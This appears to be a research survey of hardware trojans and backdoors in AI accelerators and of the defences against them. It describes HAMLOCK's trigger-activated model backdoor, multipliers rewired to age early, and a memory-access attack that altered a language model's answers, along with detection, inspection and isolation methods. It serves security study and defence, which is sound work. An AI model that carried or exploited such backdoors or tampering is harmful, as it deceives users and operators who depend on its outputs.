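Further training usually weakens a backdoor by teaching the model the right label for triggered images. HAMLOCK's model already gives the right label, so there is little error for training to correct by changing the altered neuron. The one-neuron attack succeeded every time after fine-tuning, even when the defender trained on images that contained the attacker's pattern. The three-neuron version's success rate was between 89.5 and 96.8 percent after fine-tuning or pruning, except on handwritten digits, where it stayed at 100 percent.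 (The paper's text gives 100 percent throughout, which contradicts its own results.) Pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on ordinary images, so the researchers adjusted the altered neuron to activate slightly on those images.

Someone who tests the chip without the model is unlikely to set off the trojan by accident, because it reacts to particular values from one neuron in that model. The attacker can also make the trigger stricter. Amgain and colleagues tried a version that used a square in each bottom corner of the image. It worked every time both squares were present and had no effect with only one. They also describe adding a counter, which would keep the trojan inactive through most acceptance tests.

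The attacker has to plan both halves together. They need the model's architecture and weights, a chance to edit some of the weights, and a few sample images. The three-neuron attack still worked 70 percent of the time when the researchers prepared it with only five images. The attacker also has to know which part of the chip will compute each altered neuron. On a chip designed for a single model, this is fixed in advance. On an accelerator that runs many models, the attacker would have to control the compiler, which assigns a model's calculations to the hardware, and make it send the altered neurons to the parts with the trojan. Amgain and colleagues say this would take little effort, but they studied specialised chips for small devices and explicitly leave out GPUs.

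HAMLOCK changes the stored model's weights, which gives it a weakness that *Evil from Within* does not have. A company that trains its own model and hands it to a dishonest chip maker still has the original, and would discover the edit if it could compare the two. But Amgain and colleagues argue that reading the weights back from a finished device is practically impossible. A company that downloaded an already altered model has no original to compare, and the file's fingerprint would match the one in the repository.

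### Multipliers that wear out early

Both attacks leave the chip's arithmetic correct. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes a way to make that arithmetic fail after some years of use. The attack targets the multiply-accumulate unit, the circuit that multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running total. Accelerators such as TPUs contain large grids of these units.

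A multiplier consists largely of full adders, small circuits that add three bits. The order of the bits doesn't affect their sum, so an attacker can swap two of an adder's input wires without changing any result. But the swap changes which transistors each wire connects to, and one common type, called PMOS, wears while its input is 0. Its threshold voltage rises and it switches more slowly. An attacker can therefore make the multiplier's slowest path age faster than the manufacturer expects by connecting the wire that most often carries a 0 to a PMOS transistor on that path.

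Manufacturers leave spare time in each clock cycle to allow for normal ageing. Suppose a new multiplier needs at most 0.8 nanoseconds and the clock allows 1. After four years of wear it might need 0.95, which is still fast enough. In Heidary and Joardar's simulation of an 8-bit multiplier, rewiring the slowest path added a further 29 percent of the original delay over four years. That would bring the total in our example to about 1.18 nanoseconds, so the chip would sometimes read a result before it was ready. A different multiplier design slowed by 48 percent.

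This kind of trojan needs no added circuitry, like the cell swaps that disguise one standard gate as another. It is triggered by the passage of time, so the chip would calculate correctly when tested at the factory.

Heidary and Joardar also simulated the effect on AI models, assuming that the manufacturer had allowed for four years of worst-case normal ageing. Rewiring every adder in an 8-bit multiplier gave late results for 16 percent of all possible input pairs after four years, compared with 35 percent for a 16-bit multiplier. Rewiring only the slowest path of the 8-bit multiplier made 3 percent of results late.

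Accuracy stayed about the same in the early years, until the spare time ran out, and then fell steadily. After four years, image networks had lost an average of 51 percentage points, while a network for classifying chemical compounds had lost 26 and a transformer had lost 14. The largest loss was 64 points. VGG11, an image network running on 6-bit multipliers, fell from 82 to 22 percent on a test where guessing would score 10 percent, when only the slowest path had been rewired.

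No one has reported measuring these losses on a worn chip. The estimates depend on a mathematical model of ageing and on assumptions about how often each input is 0. The attacker also can't choose the wrong answer or the moment of failure, so the attack would suit someone who wanted to damage a manufacturer's reputation, one of the motives Heidary and Joardar suggest, more than someone who wanted to control a particular decision. An operator who replaced its accelerators before ageing used up the spare time would see little effect.

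### From labels to sentences

Only the wear experiment included a transformer, an older model called BERT, which labeled sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a loss of 14 points is worse than it sounds. Heidary and Joardar expect larger losses on harder language tasks but give no results for any.

A language model chooses from a much longer list of options than an image classifier, and it chooses again for every token. A trojan like HAMLOCK's could force one fixed token into the answer by raising that token's score. If the trigger stayed active, the model would keep repeating the token, which any user would notice. To force a whole sentence, the trojan would have to store every token in it and keep track of how many it had already forced.

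An attacker could avoid this by targeting an answer that depends on one token, such as the "yes" or "no" that another program reads before it approves a payment. Such an answer is close to image classification, where the output is a single choice among fixed labels. One token may be enough even in a longer answer, because the model generates each token based on the ones before it. If a trojan forces the first word to be "No", the model may go on to give reasons for it. None of the three hardware studies tested this.

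Random errors would also give users many more chances to notice a problem in a long output than in a single label. If a faulty chip disturbed one token in a thousand, a 500-token answer would have about a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of containing at least one disturbed token. Some of those errors would be harmless, and the model might recover from others.

In a large service with many users and accelerators, a trojan in one accelerator would have to change the right user's scores, and the altered neuron would have to run on a chip that contains the trojan. These problems do not arise on the small devices that Amgain and colleagues had in mind.

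Companies also replace their language models often. A HAMLOCK attacker would have to edit each new model before it went into service, and would probably need access to the compiler as well. Warnecke and colleagues' programmable trojan handles replacement better because the attacker can load a new list of weights, but they have to extract each new model and access the machine again. The wear attack works with any model, because the attacker chooses which adders to rewire without knowing what the chip will run.

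### Write access to a running language model

In autumn 2026 CNN reported that researchers at Eclypsium, a security company in Portland, Oregon, had changed a language model's answers through the hardware around it. The demonstration used an Nvidia computing platform. In one case the researchers remotely tampered with the model's weights and greatly increased the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, a model on the tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

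The attacker works through either the server's data processing unit, a small computer that handles networking and other tasks for the main processor, or its baseboard management controller, another small computer that lets staff manage the server remotely. From the data processing unit, the attacker can read and modify code and data in the server's memory without going through the processor, which is called direct memory access. According to Eclypsium, the attack takes less than a minute and the user notices nothing.

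For the attack to work, the attacker generally has to be on a network that can reach one of those two components, and the operator must have certain security settings switched off. Getting in may be the easier part, since the researcher HD Moore disclosed several vulnerabilities in management controllers that summer. An Eclypsium researcher had also shown a way in through a data processing unit. In *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Lyakhov bypassed the check meant to allow only approved software to start on Nvidia's BlueField-3, then attacked the host computer's memory from there. CNN does not say whether the demonstration used the same method.

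Nvidia told CNN that it had reviewed "the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry didn't already know. It added that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium replied that how well those protections work depends on how operators configure and use them. Two outside experts who read the findings at CNN's request found them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, called the attacks fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks, which supports both Nvidia's claim that the method is not new and Eclypsium's claim that it works.

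CNN also mentions a security platform that Nvidia announced the month before, which it says should guard against hardware attacks as well as stop AI agents from going rogue. This is probably the Open Agent Safety Platform. Associated Press' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026) describes one part of it, Sentry, as a layer that runs on a chip and monitors what AI agents do. The article does not explain how the platform would deal with a network component that rewrites a model's memory, which is a different problem from an agent that goes beyond its task.

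Eclypsium's attack is the only one of these demonstrations in which someone chose what a language model would tell its users. It did not use a hardware trojan, because nobody had altered a circuit. It is harder to judge how precisely they could choose the model's answers, because CNN does not name the model or report how many weights changed, how often the attack succeeded or whether the model's other answers stayed the same.

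A trojan on the path to memory, or a malicious chiplet that forged memory writes, could have the same access to the weights as a compromised data processing unit. Protections that block requests from a data processing unit would not necessarily stop a trojan inside the memory. But a data processing unit is a complete computer, so an attacker who controls it can search the memory for the model, work out what to change and do it again after the next update. A small trojan would need somebody to supply it with addresses and new values, as in *Evil from Within*.

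## Preventing and finding trojans before a chip is used

A chip company can check the circuit code before it goes to the foundry, limit what the foundry learns during manufacture, and test or dismantle finished chips. None of these covers the whole supply chain, since a code review can't find a gate added at the foundry and comparing a finished chip with its design can't reveal a trojan already in the design.

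### Checking the code

A trojan as small as two gates may take up a single line of code, so a human reviewer can easily miss it. Simulating the design helps only if a simulated input happens to activate the trigger.

Formal verification doesn't depend on that kind of luck. In one form, information-flow tracking, engineers label certain signals as secret and software works out where the secrets can travel. Consider the trojan in which a rare input makes a multiplexer send out secret data. If s is the trigger, k is a bit of the secret and d is the normal data, the output is

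out = (s AND k) OR (NOT s AND d)

The secret reaches the output whenever s is 1. The engineer writes a rule that forbids this, and the software searches for any sequence of inputs that sets s to 1. The search works the same way whether one input in two does so or one in 4.3 billion. If the software proves that no such sequence exists, the design cannot leak the secret in this way.

Such proofs become harder as circuits grow. A circuit with 100 bits of storage has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible states. Verification software doesn't list them one by one, but *TrojanWhisper* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) still names this explosion of states as a critical limitation of formal methods. Someone also has to write the right rule. In an AI accelerator, the weights are supposed to affect the output, so the rule has to allow the path from the weights to the output and forbid all others, and a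 trojan that hid data in the model's answers would use the permitted path.

In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used an automated system based on language models to examine part of the Nvidia Deep Learning Accelerator, whose design code is public. They chose the module that passes configuration requests to 17 other units, including some that control data transfers to and from memory. Each request has 50 bits: 32 for data, 16 for an address and two for the request type. No bit identifies the sender or its privileges, so the module cannot tell an authorised request from an unauthorised one.

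The system wrote 31 test requests and ran them in a simulation. The module accepted all of them, and 30 (29 writes and one read) reached the units they were addressed to. The other request was for an address that didn't match any unit.

This is not a trojan, and Hasan and colleagues do not claim that an attacker could exploit it in a real product. Another part of the chip may block unauthorised requests before they reach the module. Hasan and colleagues recommend adding such a filter, including the sender's identity in each request, or making the module check authorisation before it accepts a request. A reader can tell from the request format that the module can't check privileges, so the case study is weak evidence that language models can find a well-hidden trojan. Outsiders also can't repeat the exercise on Nvidia's commercial GPUs without access to the GPUs' code.

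### Learned detectors and the base-rate problem

Other tools learn what a trojan looks like from examples. PEARL, from the University of Missouri, prompts a general-purpose language model to decide whether circuit code contains a trojan and explain its answer, sometimes giving it one or more solved examples. According to TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate*, PEARL was up to 97 percent accurate with GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 91 percent accurate with DeepSeek-V2. The tests used Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with trojans, and the ISCAS circuits, which date from 1985 and 1989 and are tiny compared with an accelerator.

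Another weakness of public test sets is that a language model may have seen them in training. Knechtel and colleagues cite a study of recent commercial models that found nearly 100 percent contamination on standard benchmarks for writing circuit code. That study was not about trojan detection, but the same problem could affect Trust-Hub.

In *TrojanLoC*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a larger test set from about 4,000 clean designs. They had GPT-4.1 write four altered versions of each: one that changes what the circuit does, one that leaks information, one that stops the circuit from working and one that slows it down. They then removed comments and variable names that would reveal the trojan. In their detector, a language model trained on circuit code turns each module into a list of numbers, and a much smaller program uses the list to predict whether the module contains a trojan.

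The detector scored 0.99 on F1, a measure that combines precision P (the share of flagged modules that really contain a trojan) with recall R (the share of trojans that the detector flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

About 80 percent of the modules in the data contain a trojan, which makes a high F1 easier to achieve. A program that flagged every module would have a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.89. One of the older detectors in the comparison scored 0.88. Simply asking GPT-4o gave 0.96, so TrojanLoC's advantage over it was small by this measure.

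TrojanLoC can also flag suspicious lines, with an F1 score of 0.88 to 0.89 for trojan lines. Xiao and colleagues say that when the tool ranks lines by suspicion, the real trojan lines consistently appear in the top 3 to 5 percent. The test modules average 113 lines, so a reviewer would need to read about six lines per module. At the same rate, a reviewer would need to read up to 50,000 lines of a million-line design.

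A trojan written by GPT-4.1 may be easier to recognise than one written by a spy who wants to avoid detection. The demonstration of VeriChat, another recent tool, has a similar limitation because VeriChat's own team planted the trojan. Attackers can also rewrite a trojan until a learned detector no longer recognises it, which usually worked in research described by Knechtel and colleagues. They add that no such tools yet exist specifically for chiplet systems, where the trojan may depend on how several chips communicate.

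Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if trojans are rare. Suppose a detector is right 97 percent of the time on both clean and altered modules, and one module in 10,000 is altered. Out of a million modules:

| | Altered modules | Clean modules |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 97 | 29,997 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 969,903 |

The detector raises about 300 false alarms for each trojan it finds. Nobody knows how common trojans are, and the ratio is worse if they are rarer than one in 10,000.

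TrojanLoC would have the same problem. Out of 1,000 test modules, about 800 contain a trojan. With precision and recall both at 0.99, the tool flags about 792 of those and 8 of the 200 clean modules, or roughly 4 percent of the clean ones. If only one module in 10,000 were altered, that rate would produce about 400 false alarms for each real trojan.

Running a second detector on the flagged modules would help. If it were also 97 percent accurate and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 900 false alarms and still flag 94 of the 100 trojans. But two detectors trained on similar examples are likely to make similar mistakes.

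### Keeping information from the foundry

In split manufacturing, no single untrusted factory sees the whole design. In the original version, one factory makes the transistors and the lowest wires, and another adds the remaining wiring. In a package of chiplets, the natural place to split the work is the interposer. According to Williams and colleagues, a foundry making only the chiplets never sees the interposer's wiring, so it cannot work out the complete system or identify the best places for a trojan.

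Suppose a chiplet has four identical ports, which the interposer connects to a CPU, a memory stack, a network and another accelerator. The interposer could connect the ports in 24 ways, so the foundry would not know which port would carry the data it wanted. The foundry would have to guess or attach a trojan to all four.

Real ports are rarely identical, though, and a foundry could probably recognise a memory interface from its circuits. The supplier of an HBM base die knows that the model's weights will pass through it, however the interposer is wired. Split manufacturing also does nothing about a trojan that the chiplet's own designer put there. It requires a trusted interposer maker that does not share information with the chiplet foundry, and it offers little protection if one company makes both. With an active interposer, the designer can also move some of the logic to the trusted factory.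 (Such an interposer can also check messages while the chip is running, which is a separate defence.)

Designers can also make a layout harder to alter, for example by leaving less space for extra gates. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams, totalling 23 chip designers, tried to protect layouts for a 7-nanometre process while three attackers kept trying new ways to insert trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit. The contest took place entirely in design software, so it did not test whether the trojans would work in manufactured chips.

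A simpler precaution is to protect the layout file on its way to the foundry. Dorschel and colleagues recommend authenticating the file, restricting who can access it and recording every change. These steps would stop someone who intercepts the file but not a foundry employee who has to work with it.

### Testing finished chips

Factories test chips for manufacturing defects by applying inputs and checking the outputs, but a trojan with a rare trigger can escape these tests. If a tester could apply a billion random patterns per second, a trigger that needs one exact pattern on 32 wires would fire after about four seconds on average, while one that needs an exact pattern on 64 wires would take about 585 years. Even if the trigger fires, the test detects the trojan only if the payload changes an output that the tester is checking.

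Many chips test themselves and compress the results into a short signature to save space. Different results can produce the same signature, and *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) deals with trojans that exploit this to pass the self-test.

A trojan without a trigger is easier to catch. The backdoor that Dorschel and colleagues designed for a small processor core needs only three cell swaps on a 65-nanometre process or two on a 28-nanometre one. It makes the access privilege check always succeed, so any program can read protected memory. A tester would discover it by running an ordinary program that tries to do something forbidden. Dorschel and colleagues say that adding a trigger would make the backdoor stealthier but require significantly more swaps.

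*COVERT* (2026) proposes better tests for off-the-shelf processors. The buyer usually has documentation of the processor's instructions and events such as interrupts, but may not have a trusted copy of the design. The method looks for events that rarely occur inside an open-source processor with the same instruction set. A language model then writes programs that cause those events and may also activate trojan triggers in the purchased chip. This works only if the two processors are similar enough inside, so testing a commercial GPU would require an open design that resembles it.

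Testers can also look for a trojan's physical effects. An added gate uses power and may slow signals on the wires it is attached to, even while the trojan is inactive. One method places ring oscillators across the chip. These are loops of inverters that switch continuously at a speed that depends on the local voltage. If extra circuitry nearby draws current, the voltage drops and the oscillator slows slightly.

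A trojan can change a chip's power use very little. The key-stealing trojan of Das and colleagues added only 0.07 percent to the power use of one encryption block, and HAMLOCK's circuits would add proportionally even less to a larger accelerator. Power use also differs between chips of the same design because manufacturing is not perfectly uniform. If it typically varied by 5 percent, a tester would have to average about 5,100 chips to reduce the typical error to 0.07 percent, and would need about as many clean chips for comparison.

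A chip that is known to contain no trojan is called a golden chip, and it is often impossible to get one. If the trojan is in the design or in the masks that the foundry uses to print the circuit, every chip has it, so comparing the chips with each other finds nothing. The surest way to confirm that a chip is clean is to take it apart, which destroys it. A laboratory can measure several chips before dismantling them and, if they are clean, use the saved measurements as the reference for other chips. If the inspection misses a trojan, though, the reference will come from an infected chip.

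### Comparing the silicon with the design

The most direct way to find a foundry trojan is to look at the circuit. This requires the original layout file but no golden chip. In the version with the best published evidence, a laboratory removes material from the back of the chip and photographs the bottom of the transistors with a scanning electron microscope. Vias, the vertical connections between layers, appear as bright dots. Software then checks whether the pattern in each cell matches the layout.

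In 2023 Puschner and colleagues tested this on four chips, made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. They made 40 changes to the layout files, rather than to the chips, so that the two no longer matched. The software found 37 of the changes, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip.

Of the 40 changes, 24 (six per chip) replaced one standard cell with another. Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed these 24 in 2026. Puschner and colleagues had used a single example of each kind of cell as the reference image, whereas Dorschel and colleagues combined 50 examples to remove noise and compared only the positions of the vias. Their software flags a cell if it matches another kind of cell better than the kind it is supposed to be.

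| Process | Found, 2023 method | False alarms, 2023 method | Found, 2026 method | False alarms, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method missed none of the changes. Dorschel and colleagues say it also reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but their figures show a reduction on only two. On the 65-nanometre chip, it often mistook bright spots in the images for vias. The researchers suggest using both methods together because the older one handles that problem better. For the 28-nanometre chip, the analysis took about a day on a laptop, plus two to four hours of manual review. The microscopy is much more expensive than the analysis.

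The method found all 24 changes, but Puschner and colleagues had not chosen replacements that looked like the original cells, so a careful attacker might still evade it. Dorschel and colleagues therefore compared every pair of cells that have the same width but different functions. They scored each pair by the share of vias that line up, so a pair with 12 of 16 vias matching scores 0.75. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older processes and 0.5 for the 28-nanometre one.

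Five pairs on the 28-nanometre process scored a perfect 1, as did one pair each on the 90- and 40-nanometre processes. No pair on the 65-nanometre process did, although one came close. When Dorschel and colleagues simulated swaps between the cells in these identical pairs, both methods missed most or all of the swaps. A sharper microscope would not help if the patterns are the same. Imaging the doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, might reveal some of the swaps, but doing this for a whole chip would be expensive.

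The designer can remove the problem by not using the look-alike cells. An attacker could still insert one, but it would look different from the cell it replaced, so the inspection should reveal the change. Dorschel and colleagues excluded nine kinds of cell from the 28-nanometre version of their processor core. This increased the area by only 0.013 percent, delays by 0.047 percent and power use by 0.022 percent.

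They expect more look-alike cells on newer processes, where layouts are more regular. They base this on four cell libraries, the newest of which is for a 28-nanometre process, whereas Rubin uses a 3-nanometre one. Neither study tested a stacked package. A laboratory inspecting one in the same way would have to separate the GPU dies, the interposer and every layer of each HBM stack without damaging the circuits it needed to photograph. It would also need layout files from each company that designed a part. X-ray tomography can produce a three-dimensional image without destroying the chip, but at the required resolution it has so far needed a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. Infrared imaging is simpler but shows less detail.

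Because imaging destroys the chip, a company can inspect only a sample. If a foundry put a trojan in every chip, imaging one would be enough. If it altered only one chip in a hundred, the company would have to image 299 randomly chosen chips for a 95 percent chance of including an altered one.

### Allegations and confirmed cases

The best-known technical finding in a commercial chip dates from 2012, when Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs reported an undocumented function in the ProASIC3, a reconfigurable Actel chip with military uses. They said the function was protected by a secret key, which they had extracted by measuring the chip's power consumption. Anyone with the key could get past protections on the chip's configuration. Microsemi, which had bought Actel, denied designing any feature to bypass its customers' security, and described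 an internal test facility that was disabled by default on the chips it shipped.

Some press reports blamed China, but Skorobogatov and Woods had no evidence that a foundry or a foreign government had added the function. Critics thought it was a leftover debugging feature. The dispute was mainly about intent, which examining the circuit can't settle.

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server circuit boards made for the US company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the companies' denials, and an outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware on the boards it tested. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a further article in 2021, but nobody has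 publicly produced one of the boards. The alleged attack involved adding a separate component to a circuit board rather than changing the circuits inside a chip.

The allegation most relevant to AI involves Nvidia's H20, an accelerator made for the Chinese market. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor security risks in the chip. It cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and outsiders cannot verify Nvidia's denial because they do not have the necessary design files.

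No hardware trojan has been publicly confirmed in a commercial AI chip. Researchers have put working trojans into test chips and FPGAs, which shows that trojans are possible but not that anyone has used one against an AI company. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that commercial AI chips contain no trojans, because the most reliable inspections destroy the chip and require files that its maker keeps secret.

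## Restricting what an untrusted chiplet or accelerator can reach

Inspection can miss a trojan, so a designer may prefer to assume that some component is malicious and limit which memory it can use. Computers already limit the memory available to devices with direct memory access, such as graphics and network cards, using a circuit called the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) to check their requests.

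### The ordinary barrier

An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) is the usual defence against direct memory access attacks like the one Eclypsium demonstrated through a data processing unit. Before a transfer, the operating system adds a region of memory to the device's table, and it removes the region afterwards. The IOMMU checks each request and lets it through only if it is for an address in that table. If a network card has permission to use only a 64-kilobyte buffer, a trojan in the card can't read the gigabytes around it.

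The checks take time, so designers may weaken them to gain speed. *IOMMU Deferred Invalidation Vulnerability*, by Rajapaksha, Delshadtehrani and colleagues, notes that an IOMMU reduces throughput when devices transfer a lot of data. The IOMMU keeps recent table entries in a small cache to look up addresses faster. The operating system can save more time by clearing old entries in batches, but until it clears them, a malicious device can still use memory that should be closed to it.

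An IOMMU also has to leave some memory open for the device to work. In *GPUBreach* (2026), Lin, Yan and colleagues at the University of Toronto attacked a GPU by accessing its memory in a pattern that flips nearby bits. The flipped bits changed the GPU's address tables, which gave the attacker access to the rest of the GPU's memory. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attacker then gained higher privileges on the CPU even though the IOMMU was on. Lin and colleagues used an unaltered GPU, but a trojan inside a GPU could start with the same access to the GPU's memory and to any CPU memory that the driver shares with it.

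An IOMMU usually sits between devices and the CPU's memory, so it doesn't stop one chiplet in a GPU package from reading another chiplet's HBM. *ShareMMU* describes a related problem in systems with many untrusted accelerators from outside vendors. IOMMUs are too limited for these systems, so designers add large address-translation caches shared by many accelerators and programs, which create new security risks.

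### Accelerators that act for the wrong program

Suppose a camera app and a banking app use the same accelerator, and the operating system stops the camera app from reading the banking app's memory. The camera app can instead command the accelerator to read from an address in the banking app's memory and write the result to the camera app's buffer. If the accelerator can reach both addresses and does not check who sent the command, the camera app gets the data. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, because a program gets a component with broader access to misuse that access on its behalf.

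Danduri and Machiry (2026), in *Speed Kills*, looked for this weakness in seven accelerators for phones, cameras and other small devices. The vendors were Google, Nvidia, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip. Danduri and Machiry used a language model, together with analysis of the accelerators' software, to work out how each one handles memory. They found the attack feasible on six of the seven, and estimate that it affects more than 128 chip designs and 100 million devices. The vendors acknowledged the findings. (The New Indian Express attributes the study to New York University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, but the paper's public record names no university.)

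*Speed Kills*, a set of slides from an earlier talk by Danduri, explains the cause on an NXP chip. The CPU keeps a separate address table for each program, but the accelerator uses one table for all of them. The accelerator doesn't record which program sent a command or which memory that program may use. To save time, the vendor also gave the accelerator access to whole regions of memory instead of only the buffers each task needed. An attacker without a malicious app could take over an ordinary one, and Danduri says corrupting four bytes of that app's memory is enough to run the exploit.

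One remedy in the slides is for the accelerator's driver to check the addresses in every command, and another is to have the CPU confirm an address before the accelerator uses it. Danduri and Machiry tested a defence that validates accesses on demand, which added about 15 percent to the running time in simulation.

The result does not transfer directly to data-centre GPUs, which have different hardware and drivers, but it shows that a barrier's protection depends on how finely its tables divide memory. An IOMMU with a single table for the whole accelerator would also have let the camera app's command through, because both addresses would have been in that table. Some IOMMUs can keep a separate table for each program, but a trojan in the accelerator could label a request as coming from a different program.

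### A security chiplet or a trusted interposer

In a package of chiplets, a component that the designer trusts has to enforce the rules. According to Williams and colleagues, most proposals use a dedicated security chiplet as the root of trust. This chiplet checks that the other chiplets are authentic, manages the trusted execution environments and sets up links between chiplets with known identities.

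Aghanoury, Ghosh and Sehatbakhsh (2025), in *Security Helper Chiplets*, examined whether this would be affordable. They model the cost of designing k versions of a product as

design cost = cost of one design × (ku + r(1 − u))

where u is the share of the work that must be redone for each version and r measures how much of the rest the company can't reuse. They set u at 10 percent and r at 1, so six versions cost 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 times as much to design as one. With single-die chips, the company would pay the full design cost six times. Chiplets cost more to assemble, though, and in the model they became cheaper overall only after more than six versions.

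Williams and colleagues object that an untrusted factory could put a trojan in the security chiplet itself. A company could avoid this by having a trusted factory make that chiplet, since Aghanoury and colleagues already assume it uses an old 65-nanometre process. A harder objection to answer is that the security chiplet receives only the messages that the on-package network sends it, so a malicious chiplet might bypass it when communicating with neighbouring chiplets.

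Sending every message to the security chiplet would be slow. Aghanoury and colleagues simulated delays of two and eight clock cycles for security checks and concluded that frequent checks should stay on the main chip and only infrequent ones should move to a separate chiplet. By that reasoning, checks on memory requests, which are very frequent, belong on the main chip, but the main chip can't be trusted to check itself if it is the suspect component.

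An active interposer avoids both problems if the network between the chiplets runs through it. Every message between chiplets must then cross the interposer, which can check it. If a trusted factory makes the interposer, a trojan in a chiplet cannot alter the checking circuits.

### One request through a transaction monitor

Williams and colleagues describe a circuit called a transaction monitor, which sits between each chiplet and the interposer's network. Suppose a network chiplet wants to write a four-digit number to address 4037, and its rule allows it to write to addresses 4000 to 4099. (Real monitors compare binary digits, but decimal ones work the same way.)

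1. **Sender.** The request enters the interposer through the network chiplet's own connection. The circuit that attaches the sender's identity is inside the interposer, so the chiplet cannot pretend to be the CPU.
2. **Address.** The monitor looks for a rule that covers this sender. The rule has a base address, 4000, and a mask that says to compare only the first two digits. Both 4000 and 4037 start with 40, so the address matches. The rule also permits writing.
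3. **Data.** A second set of rules lists values that must not appear in certain parts of memory. If an encryption key is 7291 and the request would write 7291 to shared memory, the monitor blocks it.
4. **Decision.** If the request passes both checks, it continues to memory. Otherwise the monitor discards it and returns an error to the chiplet.

A request for address 8125, where the weights might be stored, would fail at the second step. The monitor blocks any request that no rule allows, so a missing rule causes an error rather than a leak.

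The data rule is much weaker than the address rule. A trojan that knew about it could add 1 to the key before writing it, and the monitor would let 7292 through. For weights, a list of forbidden values would hardly work even against a trojan that didn't disguise them. A two-byte weight can take only 65,536 values, and ordinary data contain the same values, so a monitor that blocked them all would block nearly everything.

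The monitor can also help detect altered memory. It calculates a short check code for the data and stores it in a separate, trusted memory chiplet. When a chiplet reads the data back, the monitor checks the data against the stored code. The codes Williams and colleagues mention are ordinary error-detecting codes designed for accidental faults, although they call them cryptographic. An attacker who knows the formula can choose changes that leave the code the same. For example, flipping any two bits of the data does not change a single parity bit, the simplest such code.

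### Checking coherence messages

A transaction monitor enforces memory permissions but does not account for cache coherence. Chacon and colleagues argued that it would therefore not detect GETXspy, the covert channel in which a program signals to a trojan through legitimate write requests to its own memory. They proposed coherence message checkers, which also sit in the interposer. One kind checks messages from the chiplets, and another filters messages from the memory controllers.

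Both kinds use the same permission table. The simulated system divides 4 gigabytes of memory into 64 regions of 64 megabytes. For each region, the table has two bits per chiplet: 00 for no access, 01 for reading only and 11 for reading and writing. Address 1,000,000,000 falls in region 14, so the checker looks up entry 14. With eight chiplets, the whole table takes 128 bytes. The interposer holds twelve copies, one for each of the eight chiplets and four memory controllers.

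The checker at the chiplet boundary compares each message with the table and verifies that the listed sender is a core on that chiplet. If chiplet 0 contains cores 0 to 7, for example, the checker rejects any message from it that lists core 12 as the sender. It also rejects message types that the protocol does not allow between that sender and destination. It can't detect core 3 impersonating core 5 on the same chiplet, because the design only protects chiplets from each other.

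The checker at the memory controller stops GETXspy by controlling which chiplets receive the broadcast. When the spy writes to a line in its private region, the directory tries to notify every core. The trojan's chiplet has no access to that region, so the checker withholds the message from it and replies to the spy's core in its place, which lets the write finish. This is safe because a chiplet without access to a region cannot have a valid copy of that region's data.

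Chacon and colleagues ran GETXspy on the simulated system with the checkers on, and the trojan received none of the spy's requests. They also injected messages with false senders, altered types or wrong destinations, and the checkers caught them before they entered the interposer's network. They published these tests before describing the forging attack, in which a trojan takes ownership of a victim's data and overwrites it. The checker at the chiplet boundary should stop that attack at its first request if the trojan's chiplet has no permission to write to the region.

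The protection is much weaker when two chiplets share a region. A spy and a trojan that both have access to it could still communicate through GETXspy, since the trojan's chiplet is allowed to receive the broadcasts. A trojan with write permission could also forge data there. CPUs and accelerators normally share some memory for prompts and results, so the designer should keep the shared regions small and use them only for that data.

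A transaction monitor rejects a bad request and lets the system keep running, but a coherence message checker stops the whole system. A trojan could use this to take an AI service offline with a single forbidden request, although the alarm would at least reveal that something was wrong. Chacon and colleagues chose to stop the whole system because blocking only the offending chiplet could leave other cores waiting forever for a reply, unless the designer made major changes to the coherence protocol.

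### What the checks cost

Chacon and colleagues measured the slowdown on the same simulated 64-core system. The interposer ran at 250 megahertz, a quarter of the cores' speed, to reflect its older manufacturing process. A subset of the programs in SPEC 2006, a standard set of processor tests, ran about 4 percent slower on average. Several hardly slowed down, but sphinx3, a speech recognition program, slowed by about 27 percent.

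The difference depends mostly on how often a program has to go beyond its caches. In sphinx3, about 68 percent of requests to the second-level cache missed, so the program sent many more messages through the checkers. Adding more queues to the network for waiting messages reduced the average loss to about 2 percent. When two programs ran at once on separate chiplets, the results ranged from 5 percent slower to 6 percent faster. The checkers can speed up a busy system because they remove broadcasts that some chiplets don't need.

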